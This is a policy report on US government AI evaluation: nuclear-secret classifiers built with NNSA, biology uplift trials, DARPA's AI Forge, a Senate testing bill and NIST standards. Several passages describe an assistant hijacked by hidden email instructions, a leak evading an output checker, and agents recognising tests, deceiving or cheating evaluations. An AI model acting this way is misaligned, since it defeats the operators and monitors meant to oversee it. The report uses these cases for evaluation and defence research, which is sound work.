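Another agency can hire a laboratory by transferring money to the department. The Center could therefore have a laboratory run a test on a supercomputer the Center does not own, with scientists who hold clearances that most of the Center's staff lack. A company can pay the full cost of a project, or sign a cooperative research agreement in which both sides contribute staff and equipment. Laboratory directors can also spend a small share of their budgets on research they choose.

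Some of the laboratories' computers can run commercial models on classified networks. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The Albuquerque Journal reported that up to 15,000 scientists would have access, and that Los Alamos would move the machine to a classified network that Livermore and Sandia could also use. On such a network, testers can question a model about classified material without the developer seeing the questions, but the developer has to trust the laboratory with a copy of the model.

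### The nuclear classifier

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out. So a company cannot simply hire a physicist to write test questions on the subject and grade a model's answers. Grading is also sensitive, because pointing out the errors in an answer reveals which parts are correct.

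In April 2024, NNSA staff began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret computing environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that they later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in such an environment before.

After about a year of this testing, NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier, an AI system that sorts worrying conversations from harmless ones. NNSA listed signs that distinguish possible weapons work from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a secrecy level that let Anthropic's staff read it. Anthropic turned the list into the classifier.

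Testing the classifier was difficult because NNSA could not release secrets and Anthropic did not want to release its users' conversations. They instead tested it on invented prompts, which Anthropic generated from NNSA's examples. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

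Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. It is possible to work out the mix of prompts from these figures. If there are no false alarms, every error is a missed harmful prompt, so

accuracy = 1 − *h*(1 − *r*)

where *r* is the share of harmful prompts caught and *h* is the share of all prompts that were harmful. This gives an *h* of about 0.73, so a test of 300 prompts would have had about 220 harmful ones and only 80 harmless ones. With no false alarms in 80 attempts, the true false alarm rate could still be nearly 4 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The scores may also flatter the classifier if Anthropic had already adjusted it on similar prompts.

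As with the missile launchers, if worrying conversations are rare, even a low false alarm rate could make most alerts wrong. In real use the classifier flagged some harmless conversations, including some about events in the Middle East. Anthropic had another system summarise several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to recognise these as talk about the news. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but the testers used deliberately alarming prompts, which a careful spy would avoid.

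The published scores measure how well the classifier works, not how much Claude could help someone build a weapon. NNSA's staff had started with that second question, and their answer is presumably classified. The public has to take the department's word for it, but it is hard to see how anyone could publish a full answer safely. Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, so that other developers could work with NNSA in the same way.

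### Biology experiments and attacks on models

The laboratories' expertise is less exclusive in biology, where universities and health agencies also have many experts. But Los Alamos has biology laboratories and computer scientists on one site, and in July 2024 it announced that it would work with OpenAI on a new kind of safety evaluation (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2024).

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* appeared in December 2025. Earlier tests had mostly involved asking chatbots questions. In this study, AI models guided people without relevant training as they tried to genetically engineer *E. coli* bacteria in a laboratory to produce insulin, a routine and legal task. Los Alamos National Laboratory says the findings show ways AI can raise novices' skill at complex experiments, for good purposes or bad.

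A larger trial from outside the laboratories was less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports on 153 novices who attempted a series of laboratory tasks between June and August 2025, some with language models and some with just the internet. Only 5.2 per cent of the language-model group completed the whole series, against 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, which corresponds to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The trial is good evidence that most novices fail to complete the series with or without AI, but much weaker evidence that AI makes no difference, because with so few finishers it would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate.

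The two findings are compatible, since a chatbot may teach someone to handle bacteria without enabling them to complete a much longer procedure. The Los Alamos researchers paid for the study with the laboratory's discretionary research money, and OpenAI provided the models and technical help. They disclosed this, and the arrangement seems reasonable for a first study. The study's slowness is a bigger problem, because the paper came out 17 months after the announcement, when o1, one of the models it used, was already a year old.

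Other laboratories have built tools for finding weaknesses in models. According to FedScoop, Livermore and the department's cybersecurity office have a testbed where electricity companies and their suppliers can upload AI models and attack them. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the Center for AI Security Research uses a tool called Lantern to evaluate attacks. Its director, Edmon Begoli, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* that Lantern and a planned successor would show how models reach decisions and shorten security evaluations. This work does not obviously require nuclear secrets, and NIST's Dioptra does something similar for models of any kind. But the laboratories have the advantage of also knowing how power grids fail, so they can judge which of a model's errors would matter to a grid operator.

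### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Anthropic and OpenAI worked with the laboratories voluntarily. On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed requiring developers to undergo testing by the Energy Department.

Their bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), covers systems trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is

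*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of word pieces in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters would cross the line after training on about 17 trillion word pieces. A smaller model trained on a larger one's answers might stay below the line and still be nearly as capable.

Developers would have to take part in the programme and hand over their code, training data and weights if the department asked. Anyone who released a covered system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, which would include classified tests by teams as skilled as real attackers. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.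 It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill would ban release only by developers who do not take part or do not give the department what it asks for. It sets no pass mark, so a company that cooperated fully could release a model with terrible results, although Congress would know about them. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) overstates the bill by describing it as banning the release of a model until it meets the required safety criteria.

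The bill gives no reason for choosing the Energy Department, but it calls for classified testing and custody of companies' most valuable secrets, and the weapons laboratories are used to both. The Center would have been an odd choice, since Lutnick had just promised that it would not regulate. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) summarises an earlier bill, which lapsed, that would have given the department a similar role, evaluating AI risks as part of a programme costing $2.4 billion a year.

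The 2025 bill provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out, so the department would have to pay for an expensive programme with money meant for other work. The review also calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly become active regulation. The bill's sponsors might accept that outcome, since they want the department to recommend licensing rules.

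The bill's definitions seem to be a more serious weakness. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" to include any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that gives a long answer when its operator asked for a short one would technically count. The department would also have to collect data on harm to civil liberties, competition and labour markets, subjects in which weapons designers have no special expertise.

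The bill also faced political difficulty because President Trump was moving away from his predecessor's safety-centred approach, as FedScoop noted at the time. The Senate referred it to the commerce committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action after that. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The main bills of late 2026 would put a regulator in the Commerce Department instead.

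### The Genesis Mission

The department's biggest AI programme, the Genesis Mission, aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade; AI safety is not its main purpose. The White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which President Trump issued on 24 November 2025, directs the Secretary of Energy to build a platform combining supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories.

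Horwath (2026) reports in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* that the Genesis Mission is a $5 billion programme. Its first year produced 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Los Alamos and Sandia together lead 13 projects, on subjects such as fusion and nuclear fuel. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory leads ten and contributes to 19 others, according to its *AI at LLNL*.

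Genesis includes almost no research on whether AI is safe. The order sets security rules for vetting users, protecting classified data and controlling exports, but it assigns no one to study how AI systems fail. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* lists 33 problems, drawn up by more than 15 agencies, and none is about AI safety. They range from childhood cancer to faster design of nuclear weapons. Some include human supervision or trustworthy AI, but only as features of the tools to be developed.

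The closest entry is "Software Understanding for National Security". The government relies on a lot of old or purchased software that nobody can fully check, and the project would use AI agents and mathematical proof to establish what such software does under all conditions. Although the project uses AI as a tool for checking other software, its methods might still help with AI safety. For instance, they might prove that the office assistant's ordinary software can never send a file without human confirmation, though they would not explain why the model inside tried to send the file.

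Genesis could also create new safety problems. An AI agent with biological data and a robotic laboratory could do some of the practical work that most of the novices in the 2025 trial failed to do. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, sees the order as an opportunity to modernise oversight of research that could be misused. This would be a natural subject for the department to study, since it is building the laboratories.

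NIST joined Genesis on 4 August 2026, when it announced an agreement with the department's Office of Science. *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts* (Bennet, 2026) reports that they will work together on quantum science, biotechnology and new materials. NIST is running two of its Genesis efforts through centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure, in partnership with the non-profit MITRE (NIST, 2026). One is meant to get AI into factories faster. NIST has therefore joined mainly as a scientific laboratory, and its part in Genesis has little to do with its role in testing AI models.

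### Working for the Center or competing with it

There is a case for letting the laboratories become a full second evaluator. They have more computing power than the Center and far larger budgets. A Commerce Secretary who disliked one of their findings could not suppress it. Two evaluators can also check each other's results, as the American and British institutes could with o1.

The department now depends on the companies it would be judging. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that 11 companies have promised Genesis $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia is providing $1 billion and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google are also contributing. OpenAI's share is more than twice the most that Congress ever authorised for a year of NIST's AI work, though credits cost a company less than their list price.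 Officials who need those tools would find it awkward to report that a donor's newest model was dangerous.

The department also has its own reasons to want Genesis to succeed. Its under secretary for science, Darío Gil, leads the mission and has had to reject reports that his office was diverting other research money to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). An evaluation office under the same leadership would compete with Genesis for staff and computers. The department has no independent official for testing AI comparable to the Pentagon's director of operational testing.

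For most risks, it would be better for the laboratories to work for the Center, which already works with ten of them through TRAINS. The Center could agree the terms with the developer, commission the part of a test that needs a classified network or a biology laboratory, and combine the results with its own. For nuclear weapons, however, the department must write the test, run it and judge the answers, and the Center can do little more than arrange access and pass on what the developer is allowed to know.

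This arrangement depends on the Center having money to commission the work. If the department pays for the tests, it will decide which ones are worth doing, and safety tests will have to compete with fusion and weapons design for funding. NIST's computer security work similarly depended on other agencies' money in the 1990s. A modest appropriation that the Center could spend only at the laboratories would avoid this dependence and cost much less than building a second set of classified facilities.

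## The AI Action Plan and AI Forge, 2025–2026

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick renamed the Center, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Most of the plan concerns deregulation, data centres and exports, but it also divides a good deal of safety research among the agencies. It recommends a technology programme on interpretability (explaining why a model behaves as it does), control (making it behave as its operators intend) and adversarial robustness. DARPA would lead the programme in collaboration with the Center and the NSF.

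According to the plan's full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), experts know in general how language models work but often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. This makes a system's behaviour hard to predict, and so hard to rely on where lives are at stake. The White House therefore presents the research mainly as a way to use AI more fully in defence.

The table lists this programme and the plan's main tasks for the Center.

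| Task | Leader | Partners | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA | The Center, NSF | Research programme |
| Outside attempts to find flaws in AI systems | None named | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the Center, NSF, universities | Hackathon |
| National security risks of frontier models | The Center | Developers, agencies with weapons or cyber expertise | Evaluations |
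| Adversaries' AI systems | The Center | National security agencies | Assessments of ability, adoption and hidden flaws |
| Chinese models' political slant | The Center | None named | Research, published where appropriate |
| Keeping national security tests up to date | None named | The Center, national security agencies, research institutions | Maintained evaluations |
| Agencies' own testing | NIST, including the Center | None named | Guidelines |
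| Exchange of testing methods | The Center | Agencies, researchers | At least two meetings a year |
| Security of AI data centres | Defense, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, NIST with the Center | Industry, federally funded research centres | Technical standards |
| AI security threats to infrastructure | Homeland Security | The Center, National Cyber Director | Information-sharing centre |
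| AI assurance in intelligence agencies | Director of National Intelligence | Defense, the Center | Standard |
| Response to AI incidents | NIST, including the Center | AI and cybersecurity companies | Standards and response frameworks |

The Center leads much of the testing, and DARPA leads the research that might improve it. No one is in charge of keeping the tests up to date, and this gap has mattered more since DARPA began asking universities for new tests.

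The plan could not provide money, and Breaking Defense pointed out that it recommends actions rather than ordering them. Agencies still acted on much of it. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations and found that by late August 2026 the administration had completed a public output for seven and partly carried out 54. Another nine were in progress, and 33 could not be checked from public sources. The audit credits the Center with a working evaluation function, but most of the progress it counts elsewhere consists of announcements, requests for information and similar paperwork.

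### How AI Forge works

DARPA and the NSF launched the recommended programme, AI Forge, on 1 June 2026, according to DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026). In January they had held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. The workshop produced an agenda of 15 research challenges, five for each of the three subjects. DARPA published them in *AI Forge*, a report it promised to update every six months. DARPA's account of the workshop's attendees does not mention universities, although university teams are to do the research.

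DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. This is more convincing for some problems than for others. Few commercial customers need an agent that can work across several classification levels without leaking anything, but any company selling an office assistant already has a strong reason to stop it from obeying instructions hidden in email.

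DARPA's request to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), described projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. Universities had three weeks to describe their abilities, and nearly 130 did. DARPA asked each university whether it had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days, because the agency wants these projects to start quickly.

The non-profit Riverside Research administers the programme, and a governing council chooses the projects. *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, gives the rules for the first round. Each university could submit one proposal of up to five pages, on one challenge. The council picked some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then made the final selection. Winners sign a subcontract with Riverside Research, work for 12 months and demonstrate their results to the council.

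The first round capped each budget at $1.5 million, including overheads. That is four times what the largest grants in the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme paid per year. The cap excludes computing, which has no fixed limit, so teams had to estimate and justify their needs. These figures are for single projects and do not show what the whole programme will cost.

By late August the first call had closed, but GovSignals still listed no active projects or published outcomes. By late October DARPA had revised the agenda for the second round. The new version, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has nine challenges and adds a fourth subject, AI assurance, meaning the evidence that justifies trusting a system with a particular job. Frequent revision suits a fast-moving field, but the agenda will normally change twice during a 12-month project, so a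 team may end up answering a question that DARPA has dropped or reworded.

### Causal interpretability

The first challenge on the June list is to find out which of a model's internal mechanisms cause its decisions. DARPA says that many current methods show only correlations. For example, a researcher might run the office assistant from the earlier example on thousands of emails and find a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever it obeys a hidden instruction. The pattern might make the assistant obey, or it might be a by-product of the actual cause. Suppressing the pattern would fix the problem only if the pattern makes the assistant obey.

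Researchers can separate the two by intervening. In a technique called activation patching, they run the assistant on an email with a hidden instruction and on the same email without it. They save the activity of one component from the harmless run and copy it into the other run. If the assistant then stops forwarding the payroll, that component helped to cause the mistake. They can measure the effect as

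share of effect removed = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* − *c*)

where *a* is the probability that the assistant forwards the file when the instruction is present, *b* is the probability after the patch, and *c* is the probability when there is no instruction. If *a* is 80 per cent, *b* is 20 and *c* is 1, the patch has removed 60 of the 79 percentage points, or about 76 per cent of the effect.

That result holds for one email. The assistant may rely on a different component when the instruction is in French or comes late in a long task. Sometimes a second component takes over as soon as the researcher disables the first, so disabling the real cause can appear to have no effect. DARPA therefore wants to know how a mechanism will behave under stress and how it changes while the system is running. In a fair test, researchers would use the mechanism to predict what the assistant will do with unfamiliar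 emails and record their predictions before running it.

The work also requires access to a model's internal computations. In the first round, AI Forge offered cloud computing and credits for using companies' models, but such credits normally give access only to a model's outputs. Unless the companies allow more, teams will have to study models that anyone can download and hope that the findings apply to stronger ones. DARPA seems to have foreseen this, because another challenge is to trace the causes of failures without looking inside the model.

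### Predictive evaluation

The control part of the agenda covers ways to keep a capable system within limits set by its operators, detect when it exceeds them and correct it. It includes a challenge on testing, because operators need to know beforehand whether those limits will hold. DARPA says that today's fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict an agent's performance in real use, and that a capable agent may recognise a test and behave differently.

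DARPA wants tests that change and that interfere with the agent as it works. Testers might cut off a data source halfway through a task, or give the agent an order that contradicts an earlier one, and watch how it responds. They would also try to provoke deception and look for goals that drift over a long task. This should reveal weaknesses that a list of questions misses, though an agent that can recognize a fixed test might also recognize a staged emergency. To find out whether the new tests predict how an agent behaves in service, someone would have to compare its scores with its later service record, and military agencies hold most of those records.

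DARPA also asks for ways to estimate the risk of rare catastrophes, which average scores hide. Suppose an agent leaks a secret file only if it meets a malicious instruction, obeys it, and then gets past a separate program that checks outgoing files. If each step happens one time in 100, a leak happens once in a million tasks. Showing this directly would take about three million tasks without a leak. Testers could instead measure the second and third steps separately, with perhaps 10,000 trials each, and multiply:

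P(leak) = P(meets instruction) × P(obeys, if it meets one) × P(check fails, if it obeys)

The conditions in the last two terms are easy to get wrong. In tests on ordinary leaks, the checking program may miss one in 100. But an instruction that fools the agent might also include directions for disguising the file, and the program might miss one in five disguised files. The true risk would then be 20 times higher, or one in 50,000. The first term depends on how hard an enemy is trying, which no laboratory can measure.

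### Benchmarks that could support certification

The last robustness challenge is to measure resistance to attack well enough for officials to certify a system based on the results. DARPA asks for a formal classification of attacks, common metrics, benchmarks with realistic attackers, and test beds that turn red-team findings into repeatable evaluations.

It is hard to make these tests both realistic and repeatable. A fixed set of attacks gives every laboratory the same score, but real attackers try something else when a defence stops them, which is how many image defences from the time of GARD failed. A skilled red team adapts in the same way, but a second team may get a different result. A standard could instead fix the attacker's resources and leave the choice of attacks open. For example, it could allow 50 attempts, a set amount of computing and no knowledge of the model's internals,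 and laboratories would report how the success rate rises as they relax each limit. Two laboratories could still get different results because one had more skilled staff, but they could measure that effect by repeating the test with several teams.

Much of this is also the Center's work. NIST already has a test bed, Dioptra, and a classification of attacks. A member of the Center's staff helped write the latest edition of the classification. The Center has also measured how often hidden instructions hijack agents. In the Action Plan, the White House chose the Center to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, and predictive evaluation would be relevant to almost every such test.

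Some overlap is useful because the Center has to test new models as they come out and can rarely spend a year developing a better method, as a university team can. The risk is that AI Forge produces a second set of terms and metrics. A company might then have to pass one robustness test for military customers and a different one for everyone else, with no way to compare the scores.

The second-round agenda makes the position less clear. None of its nine titles mentions benchmarks or metrics. Predictive evaluation seems to continue under AI assurance, in the challenge "Maintain Defensible Mission Assurance Over Time", but robustness benchmarks have no obvious successor. DARPA may have spread that work across other challenges or decided to leave it to the Center.

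### Who keeps the results

In June DARPA told universities that participants in AI Forge would share intellectual property, preferably under an open-source licence, and that any university unwilling to share should not reply. The first-round rules ask for a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Teams must also disclose any earlier inventions that their work depends on. A university can keep the copyright under such a licence, but ownership matters less than usual because others can still use the software.

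The projects must also qualify as fundamental research, which the government normally lets universities publish freely. The programme's website is meant to list projects and their demonstrated outcomes. The papers and most of the software should therefore reach the public, including developers abroad.

Plans for maintaining AI Forge's results are much less settled. DARPA says it will judge the programme partly by whether it leaves behind shared tools, common standards and credible benchmarks, but neither the report nor the first-round rules name anyone to maintain them after a team's 12 months end. A benchmark for agents can become outdated within a year as models improve and attackers invent new methods. IBM's attack library outlasted GARD because it was maintained outside DARPA, whereas TrojAI's supply of test models stopped when that programme ended.

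Open licensing adds another difficulty, because published test questions can end up in developers' training data. AI Forge could release the testing software and withhold the questions, much as NIST withheld recordings in DARPA's speech tests. Someone would then have to store the questions, run the tests and write new ones. A university team will have moved on to its next grant, and a company would have a conflict of interest in keeping a test that its own models have to pass. The Center would be the natural choice, since the Action Plan already includes it among those who should maintain national security tests, but the plan does not put it in charge of that task or give it a budget for it.

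It is also not settled who would publish a bad score. On its programme page, *AI Forge*, DARPA tells companies that taking part lets them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI. The companies also form one of the programme's two advisory boards and provide credits for their models. They should be included because they know a great deal about testing, but a company that has helped design a test and supplied the model for free will expect some say when a university wants to announce that the model failed. Rules for publishing results would be easier to agree on before the results arrive.

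### Is joint sponsorship a good idea?

Each sponsor has something the others lack. DARPA can fund large, fast projects and bring in the agencies that might use the results. The NSF knows the universities. The Center has experience testing unreleased models and some sense of which measurements are reliable. Before the Action Plan came out, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had proposed a similar arrangement in which each agency would explain how its expertise could best contribute to research on AI assurance and security.

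The companies' contribution to AI Forge may be the most valuable. Matthew Marge, DARPA's programme manager, told the NSF that some research needs both massive computing and deep, mission-driven work, and that neither a university nor a company can easily combine the two alone. If AI Forge gives professors frontier-scale computing, it would remove one of the main obstacles that NSF grant-holders faced.

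People outside government who worry about AI safety have mostly liked the idea. LawAI thought all three of the plan's recommendations on interpretability and control seemed likely to help make frontier AI more secure. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post that shared Marge's letter to researchers on LessWrong, a website popular with alignment researchers, called the project a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems.

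The main drawback is that every topic must be relevant to national security. This requirement is less restrictive than it sounds, because a method for tracing the cause of a bad decision would work equally well in a hospital, but it still excludes some questions. For example, one of the June challenges concerns systems that keep learning while in use, which an enemy could corrupt by feeding them false data. DARPA states there that the operational benefits outweigh the risks and asks only how to make such systems secure. A researcher who suspects that the armed forces should not use them at all would have nothing to apply for. AI Forge also does not fill the gap in basic alignment science, because 12-month projects are better suited to building tools than to developing theory.

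Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project. Others can join, but all foreign participants, including permanent residents, must submit extra forms and identity documents and get approval before the pitch stage. Many AI researchers at American universities are foreign, and some will probably decide that a short project is not worth the trouble. The rules also exclude the Energy Department's national laboratories, even as subcontractors. This keeps the money in universities, but the teams lose access to the government's best computers and to people who know how power grids and weapons programmes fail.

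The other objection is that the Center is a weak partner beside a strong one. The White House named both the Center and the NSF as DARPA's collaborators. However, *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a set of slides from August, includes a chart of the governing council with DARPA as leader, the NSF as co-leader and no seat for the Center. The Center therefore has no formal vote on which benchmarks get built, though it is the agency most likely to need them. GovSignals lists it as one of 13 government sponsors, 11 of which are defence or intelligence bodies. The Center did help to guide the agenda, and it may well have more influence in private than the chart suggests.

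This is a milder problem than NIST's old dependence on the NSA. DARPA has no obvious interest in bad tests, and it worked well with NIST on speech recognition for years. But NIST held the test data and ran the scoring then, which was work that DARPA's teams needed. Marge includes infrastructure for test and evaluation in the chart but does not assign it to the Center. If DARPA gave the Center that job and the money to keep the tests going after each project ends, the Center would have a firmer place in the programme than a seat on the council would give it.

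## From research results to voluntary standards, 2019–2026

DARPA wants AI Forge to produce benchmarks good enough for officials to use in certifying a system. That also requires people outside the research team to agree on what to measure and how to report it, and a technical standard records such an agreement. In 2019 President Trump ordered NIST to plan the government's part in writing AI standards, and NIST published the plan that August. By 2026, most of NIST's work on testing language models was still in draft.

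### From a finding to a standard

A small example of the process is the rule that anyone who publishes a benchmark score should also publish its margin of error. In the Center's April 2026 comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and Opus 4.6 scored 91. If those questions are a random sample of the ones testers could have asked, each score has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points at the 95 per cent confidence level. The one-point gap is therefore very weak evidence that Opus 4.6 is better at answering science questions.

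Before a method of calculating a benchmark score's margin of error can become a standard, researchers have to show that it works on many models and tests. NIST did some of this work in AI 800-3, its February 2026 report on the statistics of benchmarks, using results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks.

People then have to agree on what terms mean. "Margin of error" might cover random variation in a model's answers to the same question, variation due to which questions the testers picked, or both. If a model always gives the same answers, its margin of error would be zero under the first definition but could be large under the second.

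A draft comes next. In international standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, so much of the argument is about which word to use.

The draft then goes to a standards body. The main one for AI is SC 42, a joint committee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, and INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector, represents the United States. The members vote on whether to take up a project, and a working group of experts then writes and revises the text. A full international standard is approved if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that more than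 35 national bodies and 250 experts attended SC 42's April 2026 meeting, including delegations from the United States and China.

After a standard is published, someone has to check whether products or companies conform to it. A supplier can declare that it meets the standard, a customer can test the product, or an independent assessor can issue a certificate. For the margin-of-error rule, an assessor could recalculate the margin from the test records. Auditors already certify companies against one SC 42 standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but it covers how a company manages its AI work, not how well its models behave.

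Other bodies also write AI standards. The engineers' association IEEE has several, the European body ETSI works on AI security, and the European committees CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act.

### Circular A-119

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains in Circular A-119 how agencies should apply the 1995 Act's preference for voluntary consensus standards. The current version (OMB, 2016) lists five features that a body's process must have for its standards to count as voluntary consensus standards: openness to interested parties, safeguards against any single interest dominating, due process, a way to appeal, and consensus, which means general agreement but not necessarily unanimity.

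The preference for consensus standards leaves agencies room to choose others, because OMB counts a standard as "impractical" if it would not meet the agency's needs or would be less useful than another. If no suitable consensus standard exists, as is often the case for AI, the agency can write its own or use one from outside the consensus process. In that case, OMB tells agencies to consider standards already widely used in the marketplace, which could include one that a few large companies wrote for themselves.

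The Circular also favours performance standards, which specify a result and leave the method open. For the office assistant, such a standard might require human confirmation before any file leaves the organisation. A standard that specified how to train the assistant could be obsolete when the next model is released. OMB has no general preference between a supplier's own declaration and an independent certificate, so each agency must decide how much checking an AI product needs.

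### NIST guidance and the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST can publish guidance without a standards body's vote. It wrote the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 after workshops and several rounds of public comment, but decided on the final text itself. The framework is therefore not a voluntary consensus standard, although companies often treat it like one.

The framework divides the work into four functions. A company installing the office assistant would "map" the risks by noting that the assistant reads email from strangers and can send files. It would "measure" how often hidden instructions succeed and "manage" the risk by, for instance, requiring confirmation before the assistant sends a file. It would "govern" by deciding who is responsible for these tasks. The framework has no pass mark, so a company can follow it carefully and still install an assistant that often leaks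 files.

NIST added a supplement on generative AI to its AI Risk Management Framework in July 2024. A year later, the White House recommended in its AI Action Plan that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST still listed the framework on its main AI page on 30 September 2026, along with a concept note for a version on critical infrastructure. Guidance is quicker to write than a consensus standard, but it is easier for a new administration to rewrite, because the United States would need other countries' agreement to change an SC 42 standard.

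### Zero drafts

In March 2025 NIST began an experiment that combines the two routes. NIST writes a nearly complete standard, called a zero draft, and then submits it to a standards body. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* explains that people kept telling NIST they needed some AI standards as soon as possible, and that a very wide range of experts should help write them. These demands conflict, since a larger committee usually takes longer to agree. NIST therefore collects opinions by email and at listening sessions before the formal process starts, so that people can contribute without joining a committee.

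One of the two topics NIST chose for the pilot is testing and evaluation. In July 2025, it published an outline on this topic, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*. The resulting standard would help organisations plan their tests but would not specify methods. According to NIST, the draft was still an outline at the end of July 2026.

Work on the other topic, public documentation of datasets and models, is further along. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) came out as a full draft in July 2026, and NIST took comments until 16 September. The template for models has eight main headings, including intended use, training and evaluation. Only the first, which identifies the model, is compulsory. A company could therefore give its model's name and version, leave out every test result, and still conform to the basic template.

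A more detailed version, the default profile, recommends but does not require a description of the evaluation methods and results. Anyone can write a stricter profile for a particular use. A group of hospitals, for example, could require the evaluation section for medical models. This flexibility should make the standard easier to adopt, but buyers will learn little from a claim of conformity unless the supplier names the profile.

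The draft covers a model's architecture and parameters but not the software around it. A supplier could describe the office assistant's model in full and leave out the confirmation step that protects the payroll. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that many of AI's most significant risks come from the way components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The group had found several research frameworks for documenting whole systems. NIST considers such methods less mature and has left them to future work. It also worries that if it includes one surrounding component, it will have no principled way to exclude others. This is a real drafting problem, but the exclusion leaves a serious gap for anyone buying a finished product.

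NIST does not plan to maintain the document after submitting it, but it expects to contribute heavily to the later work. INCITS/AI must first propose the project, and SC 42 must accept it. Either body could change the text or reject it.

### Guidance on automated evaluations

The Center has concentrated on how to run tests properly. On 30 January 2026 it published a draft of AI 800-2, which covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft. The comment period closed on 31 March.

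The Center took the same subject to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025, and in February 2026 NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced a list of agreed practices and open questions. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) followed in July. It builds on the Center's draft and is meant for outside evaluators, who may have little money or experience.

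One of the Network's most useful recommendations concerns the adjustments evaluators make to get a model's best performance, such as rewording the instructions. If they adjust and score on the same questions, they may end up with instructions that suit only those questions. The Network recommends dividing the questions into three sets that do not overlap: two to five questions for exploring, about 70 to 80 per cent of the rest for adjustments, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score.

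This protection makes the final score less precise. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and the model gets 70 per cent right. A score based on all 200 has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, but one based on a final set of 50 has a margin of about 13. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions matters more, so an evaluator with thousands of questions can reserve a much larger share for the final score.

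Evaluators should also check a sample of any automatic grader's marks against human judgments, record whether the model's safeguards were on, and keep full logs. They should read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or recognised the test. They should report any output that mentions being tested, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

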